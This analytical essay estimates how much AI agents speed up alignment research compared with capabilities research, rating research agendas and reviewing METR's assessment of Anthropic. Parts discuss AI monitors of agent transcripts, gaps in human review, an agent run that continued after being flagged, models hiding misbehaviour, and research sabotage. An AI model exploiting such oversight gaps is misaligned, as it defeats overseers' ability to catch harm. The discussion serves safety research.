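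Carlsmith's broader reply, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that problems that also hold back profitable automation should attract a lot of effort to solve them. He is discussing the difficulty of evaluating research, but the same reasoning applies to many institutional barriers. Anthropic also seems to adapt quickly. Employees with at least a year there were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025.

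Carlsmith acknowledges that solutions might come too late for alignment, or might be good enough only for work with lower stakes. Companies also have less commercial reason to speed up outside assessments or give safety a larger share of compute than to move engineers to wherever work has piled up. The position paper's argument is strongest for barriers that companies have less commercial reason to remove. Still, companies and governments could remove some of these barriers before any critical period begins, for example by agreeing on access for assessors.

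Nobody has measured how much of an alignment project's time goes to institutional steps, so it is hard to judge whether structure matters more than capability. If AI can't shorten those steps, they limit the overall speedup to 20x if they take 5 percent of the project's time, and to 5x if they take 20 percent.

### The pressure to remove human steps

A company can also hand a slow human step to an AI agent. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research argue that Amdahl's law makes this more tempting as AI speeds up the rest of the work. If the invented project also needed a ten-day human approval, it would take 110 days without AI, and dropping the approval would make it 1.1 times as fast. With AI the project would take 43 days, and dropping the approval would make it 1.3 times as fast. If the rest of the work eventually took only five days, dropping the approval would triple the speed. The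 incentive to drop it grows even though the approval takes ten days and serves the same purpose in all three cases. Competition adds to the pressure, because companies expect that an early lead could last.

Companies have already automated most of the review of their agents' activity. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 of the company's agent transcripts a week for possible harm, and that people read about 50 of them. Other AI systems filter the flags first and most may be harmless, so the low number isn't alarming in itself. But if a serious incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, clearing them at the normal rate would take about two years.

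Removing a human step is a real speedup if the work still gets as much oversight as it needs. Chan and colleagues call any shortfall the "oversight gap". There is no gap if agents check the work as well as people did, or if they make so few errors that it needs less checking. Otherwise, the company has only dropped a check. *Automation collapse* argues that when developers validate automated alignment research through empirical tests, people still have to do the safety assurance, much as they would for human-written methods.

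Suppose an AI monitor misses 10 percent of serious flaws, and the person who gives the ten-day approval misses 30 percent of those. Together they miss 3 percent. Without the person, 10 percent are missed and the laboratory finishes projects 1.3 times as fast, so the number of serious flaws missed each month rises more than fourfold.

The result is different if the person approves nearly everything. A reviewer who misses 95 percent of what the monitor missed lowers the share of flaws that get through only from 10 to 9.5 percent. Removing that reviewer saves ten days. It barely reduces safety, but only because the check had already stopped working. The statisticians chose their agent's preferred option 86 percent of the time, which suggests that a check could stop working without anybody noticing. In that case, the company may need to fix the check rather than remove it.

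Some human steps are slow enough to make the work less safe. OpenAI disclosed an incident in which its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Letting the monitor pause a run automatically would remove a human step and limit the damage. A mistaken pause usually delays work by a few hours, whereas a mistaken decision to release a model may be impossible to reverse, so the case for automating pauses is much stronger.

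Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and in proposals that need approval, then counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. A laboratory could run the test with and without a human step before deciding whether to remove that step. No company has published such a test of its human reviewers. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

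## How exposed different alignment agendas are

Agents save far more time on coding than on formulating problems, so they speed up some alignment agendas much more than others. An agenda is a long-running research programme with a shared aim, such as interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. An agenda's exposure is how much its slowest tasks limit its overall speedup.

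One way to judge an agenda's exposure is to start with the share of its work that falls in slow tasks, since this share limits how much automation can speed up the agenda. Exposure also depends on how easily people can check the results. If checking is hard, they have to spend extra time on it or accept work that may be wrong. Finally, it depends on whether results are useful individually or only together. A training method that makes models more honest helps even if every other project fails, but an unfinished argument that a model is safe doesn't show that it is safe.

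### Two invented profiles

The next table applies the task speedups from the invented 100-day project to two hypothetical agendas. Researchers on the benchmark-driven agenda mostly run experiments to improve a score, while those on the conceptual agenda mostly work out which questions to ask.

| Component task | Task speedup | Benchmark-driven, days without AI | Benchmark-driven, days with AI | Conceptual, days without AI | Conceptual, days with AI |
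|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulating problems | 1.25 | 5 | 4 | 40 | 32 |
| Choosing directions | 1.25 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| Reading and synthesising literature | 5 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Coding and running experiments | 10 | 70 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Interpreting results | 2 | 15 | 7.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Whole project | 4.3 and 1.7 | 100 | 23.5 | 100 | 58 |

The same agents make the first agenda 4.3 times as fast and the second only 1.7 times as fast. Better coding agents would widen the gap. If coding and reading took no time, the overall speedup would be 6.5 times for the first agenda and 1.9 times for the second.

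Progress on formulating problems would narrow it:

| Task speedup on formulating problems | Benchmark-driven agenda | Conceptual agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| No time at all | 5.1 | 3.8 |

The benchmark-driven agenda stays ahead even in the last row, because researchers on the conceptual agenda still spend 12 days choosing directions. If formulation and choosing directions sped up equally, the order would reverse once both were more than 30 times faster than without AI. But doubling the speed of formulation would already shorten the conceptual project by 28 percent, compared with 9 percent for the benchmark-driven one.

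Checking and combining results can change these figures a good deal. Ten days of checking would lower the benchmark-driven agenda's speedup from 4.3 to 3.0. Now suppose a safety argument needs four benchmark-driven projects and one conceptual project, with one researcher on each. The benchmark-driven projects are ready after 23.5 days, but the argument isn't complete until day 58. If each project instead produced a repair that was useful by itself, the developer could start using four of them a month earlier.

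*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* says that an agenda gains more from AI labour if many lines of work can proceed in parallel and if it splits easily into short sub-problems. Extra agents help much less when a field is stuck on one central problem that nobody knows how to divide.

The next table rates seven agendas by this method. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has published time shares for any of these agendas.

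| Agenda | Slowest task | Can people check the results? | Are single results useful? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against measured failures | Choosing failures and building benchmarks | Fairly well | Yes | Low |
| Red teaming and evaluations | Deciding what to test | Failures well, coverage poorly | Failures yes, clean results only together | Medium |
| Model organisms | Judging how far results carry over | Well within the organism | Partly | Medium |
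| Interpretability | Interpreting measurements | Partly, by intervening in the model | Partly | Medium |
| Scalable oversight | Choosing assumptions about human judges | Well if the answers are known | Partly | Medium to high |
| Mathematical theory and agent foundations | Choosing definitions | Proofs well, definitions poorly | Sometimes | Low for proofs, high for definitions |
| Safety cases | Combining evidence | Poorly | Only together | High |

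### Training against measured failures

Researchers on this agenda train a model to reduce a known kind of misbehaviour, as measured by benchmarks. Anthropic's August study is the best evidence that the agenda's exposure is low, because AI agents did nearly everything except choose the failures and build the benchmarks.

That result depends on quick experiments, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an agent works for days. Testing 150 methods at half an hour each takes 75 hours of machine time. If each method needed a three-day trial to check whether it fixed the failure, the same search would take 450 days, or 90 days with five trials running at once. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents run only the most promising ones.

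People also have to repeat the slow task of building benchmarks, because models outgrow them as they become more capable. For failures that nobody has seen yet, Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster on earlier generations of models to predict what will go wrong in the next.

### Red teaming and evaluations

Evaluators measure how models behave, and red teamers try to make them misbehave. Agents can write and run the tests, so most of the difficulty is in deciding what to test.

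In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how much human direction agents need when they build a benchmark. An agent running Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had to create ten tasks that test AI research skills. It revised them over ten rounds, using criticism from AI judges and the scores of models that attempted the tasks. Depending on the run, the agent got no human direction, one sentence about what to measure, or a detailed specification with a selection of sources.

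The scores of Claude Opus 5, which played no part in building the benchmarks, show how hard the finished versions were. It scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent built unaided, so that benchmark is nearly useless for telling strong models apart. On a benchmark about whether scientists' replies answer their reviewers' criticisms, it scored 83 on the version the agent built with one sentence of direction and 66 on the version built with detailed direction. On another, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the scores were 91 and 84. Detailed direction made both benchmarks harder, though the second much less so.

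The comparison has weaknesses. The unaided result comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own topic. The detailed runs combined instructions with selected sources, so it isn't clear which helped. Difficulty is also a poor measure of quality. The AI judges caught one draft that leaked its own answers and another that cited a book chapter when the agent had saved only a website's home page. An alignment team has an even harder problem, because a low score on a deception test doesn't show that the test measures deception.

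A failure that red teamers find is useful by itself because developers can try to reproduce and fix it, but a clean result is informative only if the testers looked in the right places. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that people who worked with auditing agents wanted to know whether the attacks were up to date, whether the suggestions had become repetitive and how reliably the agents detected failures. Using auditing agents therefore adds a new task, because someone has to evaluate the agents as well as the model.

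### Model organisms

Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study how misbehaviour arises and which methods detect or remove it. Building one is mostly coding, and because the researchers know what they trained into it, they can check whether a detection method works on that organism.

Working out what the result implies for other models takes longer. A probe may find a hidden goal because researchers planted it clumsily, and miss one that arose by itself. Making a hundred model organisms would not settle this if they all differed from natural misalignment in the same way. It would help if a method kept working on organisms created in different ways.

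For some purposes, mediocre work in large quantities is enough. One commenter on a forecast of research automation gave the example of records in which an attacker hides a back door in code. Researchers can test monitoring systems on thousands of these records, even if each back door would fool only an amateur. There is little direct evidence of how well agents build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. The August study suggests agents could do it well, because they trained small models to specification, though they were removing misbehaviour rather than adding it.

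### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers use tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of "features". Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable concept.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find the right feature for a concept. It gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as the Portuguese language, and access to a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B-IT. For each concept, an agent wrote test texts, compared the features that responded and submitted one. The benchmark scored that feature on how strongly it responded compared with all the others, and on whether it separated the concept from lookalikes, such as English text about Portuguese. It also tested whether increasing the feature's activity made the model produce the concept, for example by replying in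 Portuguese.

The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features that experts selected. Agents came close to the experts at separating concepts from lookalikes, with a best score of 92.9 against 98.9. They did much worse at finding features that change what the model writes, where the best score was 31.5 against 57.8. Tan and colleagues also found that agents could design good comparisons but often misread their measurements.

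Interpretation is therefore the weak step here, but experiments can check this kind of interpretation. Developers could reward agents for features that work, and the agents' overall scores already tend to rise with general capability (rank correlation 0.80). Later models may have narrowed the gap. The benchmark doesn't measure task speedup, because Tan and colleagues did not time the experts.

In *Mechanist* (2026), a person sets the objective, and agents form a hypothesis, test it with a library of 32 interpretability methods and verify the result. But automating this cycle doesn't guarantee that the methods are informative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that current interpretability tools, such as models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, give agents no clear advantage over investigating a model purely by watching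 its behaviour. If so, using those tools faster would add little.

*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* uses interpretability as its example of progress that looks better than it is. A few years ago, a method that explained 40 to 60 percent of some behaviour could produce striking results, even though the part that matters for safety might lie in the last percent. Agents could produce many more results of this kind. Finding one feature may help steer a model, but showing that the model has no hidden goal would require a nearly complete account of it.

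### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight, the search for ways to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, is partly mathematical. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that a new set of rules for debate gives worst-case guarantees, and that no other rules could do better without further assumptions about the human judgements that decide the debate.

AI can help find such proofs, but somebody has to decide which assumptions about human judges are realistic and what is worth proving. Researchers still disagree about what is worth proving. Much of the theory concerns which problems a judge could settle with help from debaters who have unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should focus on learning instead, partly because real AI systems cannot solve every problem that such debaters could.

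Experiments on debate also vary in how much automation can speed them up. Those in which one model judges another can run overnight, but those with human judges have to wait for people to read the debates. Africa points out that work on debate at Google DeepMind went slowly despite a strong team with access to automation. The work ran into problems that were hard to foresee, such as panels of judges who made the same mistakes, and it lacked good datasets to improve against. This is one informal account from March 2026, but the problems it describes are ones of formulation and interpretation, which faster coding would not have removed.

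### Mathematical theory and agent foundations

Theorists try to prove general facts about AI systems mathematically, so that safety depends less on having tested the right cases. AI is now extremely good at one part of this work, finding proofs. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 in tokens. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is especially optimistic about automating work like this, because people can evaluate it with formal methods.

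A computer can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. In one project where agents translated 200 pages of algebraic topology into computer-checkable form, the organisers fixed the statements in advance so that agents couldn't collect rewards by weakening them. They then spent a lot of effort double-checking those statements, even though topology has textbook definitions to compare them with. According to Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026), the team behind First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, believes that most research consists of working out what the question is.

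The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory organisation, has both kinds of work. It wants to estimate how often a model will behave catastrophically by analysing the model's computation, without waiting for a catastrophe to show up in a sample. A researcher at ARC illustrates the idea with whole numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number is scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 numbers are tested and 520 are even cases and 480 odd, their scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling assumes that untested numbers resemble the tested ones, so it estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a reason to expect the two cases to balance, so it counts the untested numbers as zero in total and estimates the average as 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

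Designing such estimators for different kinds of network is a crisp problem, because anyone can compare the estimators with sampling. It is also highly parallel, and ARC can give separate pieces to academics in different fields. But ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", its word for these estimators. One of its most ambitious ideas is to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but no one has turned this into a precise conjecture. The researcher says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

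ARC's history suggests that a good formulation can speed up research. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a member who first joined as an intern in 2022 describes ARC's progress in 2025 as the fastest since they joined, and credits most of it to the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling. This is one insider's impression, but it fits the conceptual profile, in which formulation takes most of the time.

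Agent foundations is even more exposed. Its researchers study what it means for any system to have beliefs and goals, and *Agent foundations* explains that they are still working out which mathematical objects to study. Commenters on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describe many of the field's problems as ill-defined or too hard. One example is reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Researchers have to decide which properties such reasoning should have before they can prove theorems about it. Another commenter had used Claude and GPT to generate more than a hundred pages of open problems for mathematicians interested in AI safety, but deciding which of them matter takes longer.

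The experience one team describes in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* matches this division. Its members found AI useful for looking up known facts, writing code and occasionally completing a dense but conceptually simple proof, but almost always useless for anything new. When a reader asked about the latest models, a team member replied that they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was still unclear whether they could help with new theory.

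### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Agents can produce much of the evidence quickly, but combining it is slow and hard to check, and the whole case fails if any necessary part fails. Safety cases therefore do badly on every part of the method.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that if the new model will do alignment research, assessors must also estimate whether people will be able to evaluate that research well enough to assess the next generation of models. An error would then affect later assessments as well as the current one.

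The outlook is better if a few independent lines of evidence are enough, because agents can then do much of the gathering and people mainly have to weigh the results. Africa attributes the view that such evidence is enough to Carlsmith, and notes that some people doubt it because aligning a superhuman system may take an argument no human could follow. If the evidence isn't enough, broad judgement remains essential and exposure stays high.

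### Two published rankings

Two forum posts from 2026 rank areas of safety research by how soon AI will automate them. One, from January, forecasts which areas will first see a tenfold speedup. It scores each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors: task length, the need for insight, available data, quality of feedback, reliance on computing power, the risk that AI sabotages the work, and companies' incentive to automate it. The forecaster chose scores after skimming papers and AI-written reports, then averaged them with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving the human scores more weight.

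The other post ranks ten areas by how soon AI could run the whole research process with little human help, assuming superhuman coding and reasoning. Its author, who was moving into the field, scored each area out of 5 for feedback quality and economic incentive, and called the result rough.

| Area | Seven-factor score | Place among five | Feedback and incentive scores | Place among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
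| Evaluations | 5.93 | 1 | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| AI control | 5.78 | 2 | 3 and 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 3 | 5 and 4 | 2 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | 4 | 3 and 5 | 1 |
| Theory or agent foundations | 4.04 | 5 | 1 and 1 | 10 |

Both posts rank AI control, which tries to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, fairly high. They also agree that theory comes last and that good feedback makes automation easier. They disagree most about scalable oversight. The second post ranks it first because companies need it to automate everything else, whereas the first post, the January forecast, gives little weight to incentives. They also disagree about evaluations, but partly because they cover different tests. The first post covers tests of dangerous capabilities, while the second also covers tests of alignment, which its author considers harder to validate.

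The January forecast combines its factors in a weighted average, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. Theory scores only 1.38 for feedback but a full 10 for needing little computing power, which accounts for almost three-quarters of its total. Needing little computing power doesn't help a theorist who can't tell good definitions from bad ones, so an average like this probably understates exposure.

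Of the results from 2026, computer-checked proofs change the scores most. If theory's feedback score rose from 1.38 to 7, its total would rise from 4.04 to 5.68, moving it from last place to third. But only proving deserves the higher score, so it would be better to score proofs and definitions separately. The benchmarks that Li and colleagues' agents built support the second post's low feedback score for evaluations. That post's 5 out of 5 for interpretability now looks too high, since agents misread measurements even where an experiment could have corrected them. Neither post has a separate entry for training against measured failures, where agents have done best.

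### What funders could conclude

A funder could decide to back the agendas that automate well. In the invented profiles, benchmark-driven and conceptual projects each took 100 researcher-days before AI. With AI, 580 researcher-days are enough for about 25 benchmark-driven projects or ten conceptual ones. To justify its funding, a conceptual project now has to be worth about two and a half times as much as a benchmark-driven one, when previously it only had to be worth the same.

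Some of this work needs no advance in agents' research ability. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating research from automating "pipelines", processes that people have already designed, such as running a fixed set of safety tests on every new model. The post argues that many pipelines are ready to be automated now. Companies will control much of the available AI labour, and *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* recommends considering which agendas their staff would find convincing. An agenda that companies adopt could do more good than a slightly more promising one that they ignore.

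The opposite conclusion is that people should work where AI is weakest. The twenty-fifth repair of a measured failure is probably worth much less than the first. One commenter on the second ranking also suspected that the hardest parts of alignment to automate are the most important. Africa recommends that grant-makers fund open-ended technical work and efforts to make vague problems precise.

These two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because AI is weak at particular tasks rather than at whole agendas. Even in the benchmark-driven profile, people spend 15.5 of the remaining 23.5 days formulating problems, choosing directions and interpreting results. A funder who pays for computing power and agents on that agenda, but not for people with good judgement, will soon have more results than anybody can use. Automation also helps theorists, and ARC is hiring someone to lead its automation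 work.

When to fund conceptual work is harder to settle. If formulation later becomes ten times faster, the conceptual project will take 30 days instead of 58, so a funder could save almost half the labour by waiting. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, argues against relying on this. He sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. People might then have only months or years to find another approach while dealing mostly with immediate threats, and AI might still be poor at conceptual work. He therefore wants people to do some of the thinking now.

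*Theory uplift differentially benefits safety*, a post from May 2026, makes a different case for theory, arguing that AI's strength in mathematics is an opportunity for safety research. A commenter objected that theory has contributed little to deep learning in twenty years. *ARC's research agenda*, an assessment by a mathematician moving into the field, considers ARC's mathematics solid but its value for safety unclear. AI that is better at proving theorems would help with the mathematics, which is the part already considered solid.

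Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He now runs ARC, so he has a stake in these estimates. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. A funder who doubts his estimates could pay for the first year and then decide whether to continue.

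## Comparison with capabilities research

AI also speeds up capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. New models then arrive sooner, and alignment researchers have less time to study each one. Making alignment research three times as fast does not help it keep up any better if models also improve three times as fast.

Suppose that without AI a company produces a new generation of models every 12 months, and that aligning each generation also takes 12 months. If capabilities research becomes four times as fast and alignment research three times as fast, the company produces four generations a year while alignment researchers align three. They fall one generation further behind every year.

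Whether they keep up also depends on how much slack they had to begin with. Let C be the time between generations and A the time it takes to align one, both without AI. If AI makes capabilities research c times as fast and alignment research a times as fast, alignment researchers keep up when A/a is no greater than C/c, or:

a / c ≥ A / C

If aligning a generation used to take six of the 12 months, alignment research needs only half the speedup of capabilities research. If it used to take 18 months, alignment research needs one and a half times the speedup. Nobody knows the true ratio, and the time alignment takes may grow as models become harder to align.

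### Tests that are too dangerous to run

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to expect a smaller speedup for alignment than for capabilities research. Researchers, human or AI, learn by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting, but the most direct tests are often the most dangerous. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but may kill them if it fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the results may not predict what happens in people.

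Capabilities researchers have many options between these extremes. A developer who wants an AI system to make money could reward it for the value of a virtual trading account, then a real account, and finally a whole company. Each reward is more direct than the last, and the financial and legal risk rises gradually. Even fuzzy tasks eventually produce a measurable result. A document about company culture is hard to grade, but a good one might raise profits, just as a good research idea eventually raises benchmark scores.

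Alignment researchers may have no such options for the systems that worry them most. Directly testing a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, would mean releasing it and seeing whether a catastrophe follows. If one did, nobody could correct the mistake and try again. The safe alternatives are proxies, and some are poor, such as whether research looks good to human reviewers.

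On this argument, agents may get worse feedback on alignment than on capabilities. If this difference persists as each generation of AI helps build the next, automated alignment research could fail even if alignment is solvable.

The argument doesn't imply that capabilities research is safe. A developer can safely measure that a model has become better at AI research, but the improved model may still be misaligned. The argument also doesn't depend on feedback being rare, which the institute's researcher expects to affect both kinds of research more equally.

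It applies less to failures that are safe to observe, such as flattery by current models. How much this helps depends on whether lessons from them carry over to superhuman models, and alignment researchers disagree about that.

They also disagree about how suddenly capabilities will increase. One reader of the institute's note replied that progress has so far been fast but continuous, with small gaps between releases. Each model would then be a fairly safe test of the methods for its successor. But the gaps are small because releases have become more frequent, so developers have less time to learn from each one. A model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious harm would also pass all the earlier tests.

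A good theory can sometimes replace a dangerous test. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, physicists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere, which nobody could safely test. Another reader pointed out that the army had to trust their calculation, and that governments and company heads could be in the same position with AI. However, the physicists could rely on well-tested physics, while alignment theorists are still choosing their definitions.

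### Slow tasks in capabilities research

Capabilities research also needs taste, judgement and computing power. In its November update, METR tested models on judgement tasks relevant to automating AI research in general. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

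These weaknesses slow both kinds of research, but they probably slow alignment more. Capabilities researchers can often reuse an existing benchmark, whereas alignment researchers have to design a new evaluation whenever they worry about a failure that nobody has measured. Scoring philosophical arguments also resembles the conceptual research that Carlsmith considers hardest to evaluate.

Limits on computing power could have the opposite effect. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's recent acceleration rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. If it does, it may slow capabilities research first, since many alignment experiments, such as those in the August study, run on small models.

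Commercial pressure may also help alignment catch up if, as Carlsmith expects, it makes AI better at conceptual thinking. This would speed up capabilities research too, but alignment could gain more if more of its work is fuzzy. In the invented profiles from the comparison of agendas, raising the task speedup on formulating problems from 1.25 to 10 increases the conceptual agenda's overall speedup from 40 to 67 percent of the benchmark-driven agenda's. But companies will train models on fuzzy work whose results they can eventually see, such as business decisions, and skill at that work may not carry over to judging whether a model has a hidden goal.

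Some alignment work already has metrics as clear as those in capabilities research. Agents have trained strong models with weak teachers and repaired ten kinds of misbehaviour, and every attempt was scored. There is little reason to expect such work to speed up less than capabilities research. But if half of alignment research resembled the benchmark-driven profile and half the conceptual one, alignment research as a whole would speed up only 2.5-fold. If capabilities research sped up 4.3-fold, like the benchmark-driven profile, alignment researchers would keep up only if aligning a generation of models took less than about 58 percent of the time between generations before automation.

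### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the speed of capabilities research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

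The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models and the date each became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that these dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before the public sees it. METR relied on Anthropic's records and did not test the unreleased models itself. Mowshowitz notes that the data from public models alone could still reflect a single jump with Mythos, but the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

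METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate of improvement compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
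| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models METR includes and the distribution of task difficulty it assumes, and most of the alternative choices fit the data about equally well. The estimate is lower when METR includes other developers, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also make the later progress look faster than it is.

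Most of the METR team supported the overall estimate of about two. The judgement rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's contribution.

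The causes are even less certain than the rate. METR credited AI with most of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was the biggest factor. Davidson thinks progress also became easier to make, for example through training with rewards, and Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to extra compute for experiments.

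Even so, slow tasks held Anthropic back less than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result is weaker evidence about fully automated research. METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

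Anthropic has a safety threshold based on the same quantity. In its August risk report, the company put the speedup from AI below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under the current rule, as described in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The rule compares capabilities research only with its own past, so it doesn't measure whether alignment research is keeping up.

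### From model progress to researcher speed

METR's twofold figure is an estimate of how much faster models improve, whereas the invented project's threefold speedup is a reduction in researchers' time, so the larger number does not show that alignment is ahead. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double capabilities progress.

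Models improve because companies use more training compute and because better algorithms get more out of it. Their growth rates add up. If the two rates start equal and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. If algorithms originally contributed twice as much as compute, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

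Researchers find better algorithms by combining their own labour with compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI does not change the supply of compute, the labour speedup has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, so a two- to threefold speedup in algorithms requires a four- to ninefold speedup in labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore roughly estimates the current labour speedup at tenfold.

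In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This fits Cotra's estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because staff had voted with emoji reactions in Slack.

By this measure, an alignment project that needs a third of the researcher time it used to would be well behind Anthropic's capabilities research. But the tenfold figure depends heavily on compute. If Anthropic increased its experimental compute in proportion to the labour speedup, as Tadepalli suggests it had reason to do, labour would need to speed up only two- to threefold before allowing for harder ideas.

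### The missing comparison

Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research. METR's assessment does not separate the two, and Anthropic dropped the part that would have checked how it divides compute between them. Anthropic has begun to publish measurements that include compute allocation. Even a precise split would not show how much each kind of research gains, because the same amount of compute could help one more than the other.

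Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. In March 2026 they proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Three of these would allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of research if companies reported safety and capabilities separately.

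| Proposed metric | What it would compare | Effort | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | AI's improvement on safety tasks and on capabilities tasks | Low once the tests exist | Most current tests cover software engineering |
| Controlled trials | People alone, AI alone, and people working with AI, on both kinds of task | High | Results depend on the tasks and on participants' skill |
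| Staff surveys | Reported productivity gains in safety teams and in teams that train models | Low | People may misjudge their own gains |

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with the tests and surveys, and call for new tests of safety work such as interpretability and red teaming. For tasks that people have also done, companies could report a time horizon for each kind of research. If the horizon for capabilities tasks doubled every four months and the horizon for safety tasks doubled every eight, that would be evidence of a widening gap.

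Controlled trials would come closest to measuring the ratio a/c. Suppose that capabilities tasks take people 40 hours without AI and 10 with it, while safety tasks take 40 and 20. AI then speeds up capabilities tasks by a factor of 4 and safety tasks by a factor of 2, so a/c is 0.5. If these tasks were representative, alignment research would keep up only if aligning a generation of models without AI took at most half the time there used to be between generations.

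Choosing representative safety tasks would be difficult. The easiest tasks to score are crisp ones, such as improving a model's result on an honesty benchmark, and AI probably speeds these up about as much as capabilities tasks. A trial that left out problem formulation and overall safety assessments could therefore miss a large gap. Researchers could include some fuzzy tasks and report them separately. Several experts could grade the results without knowing who produced them, though the experts might share blind spots.

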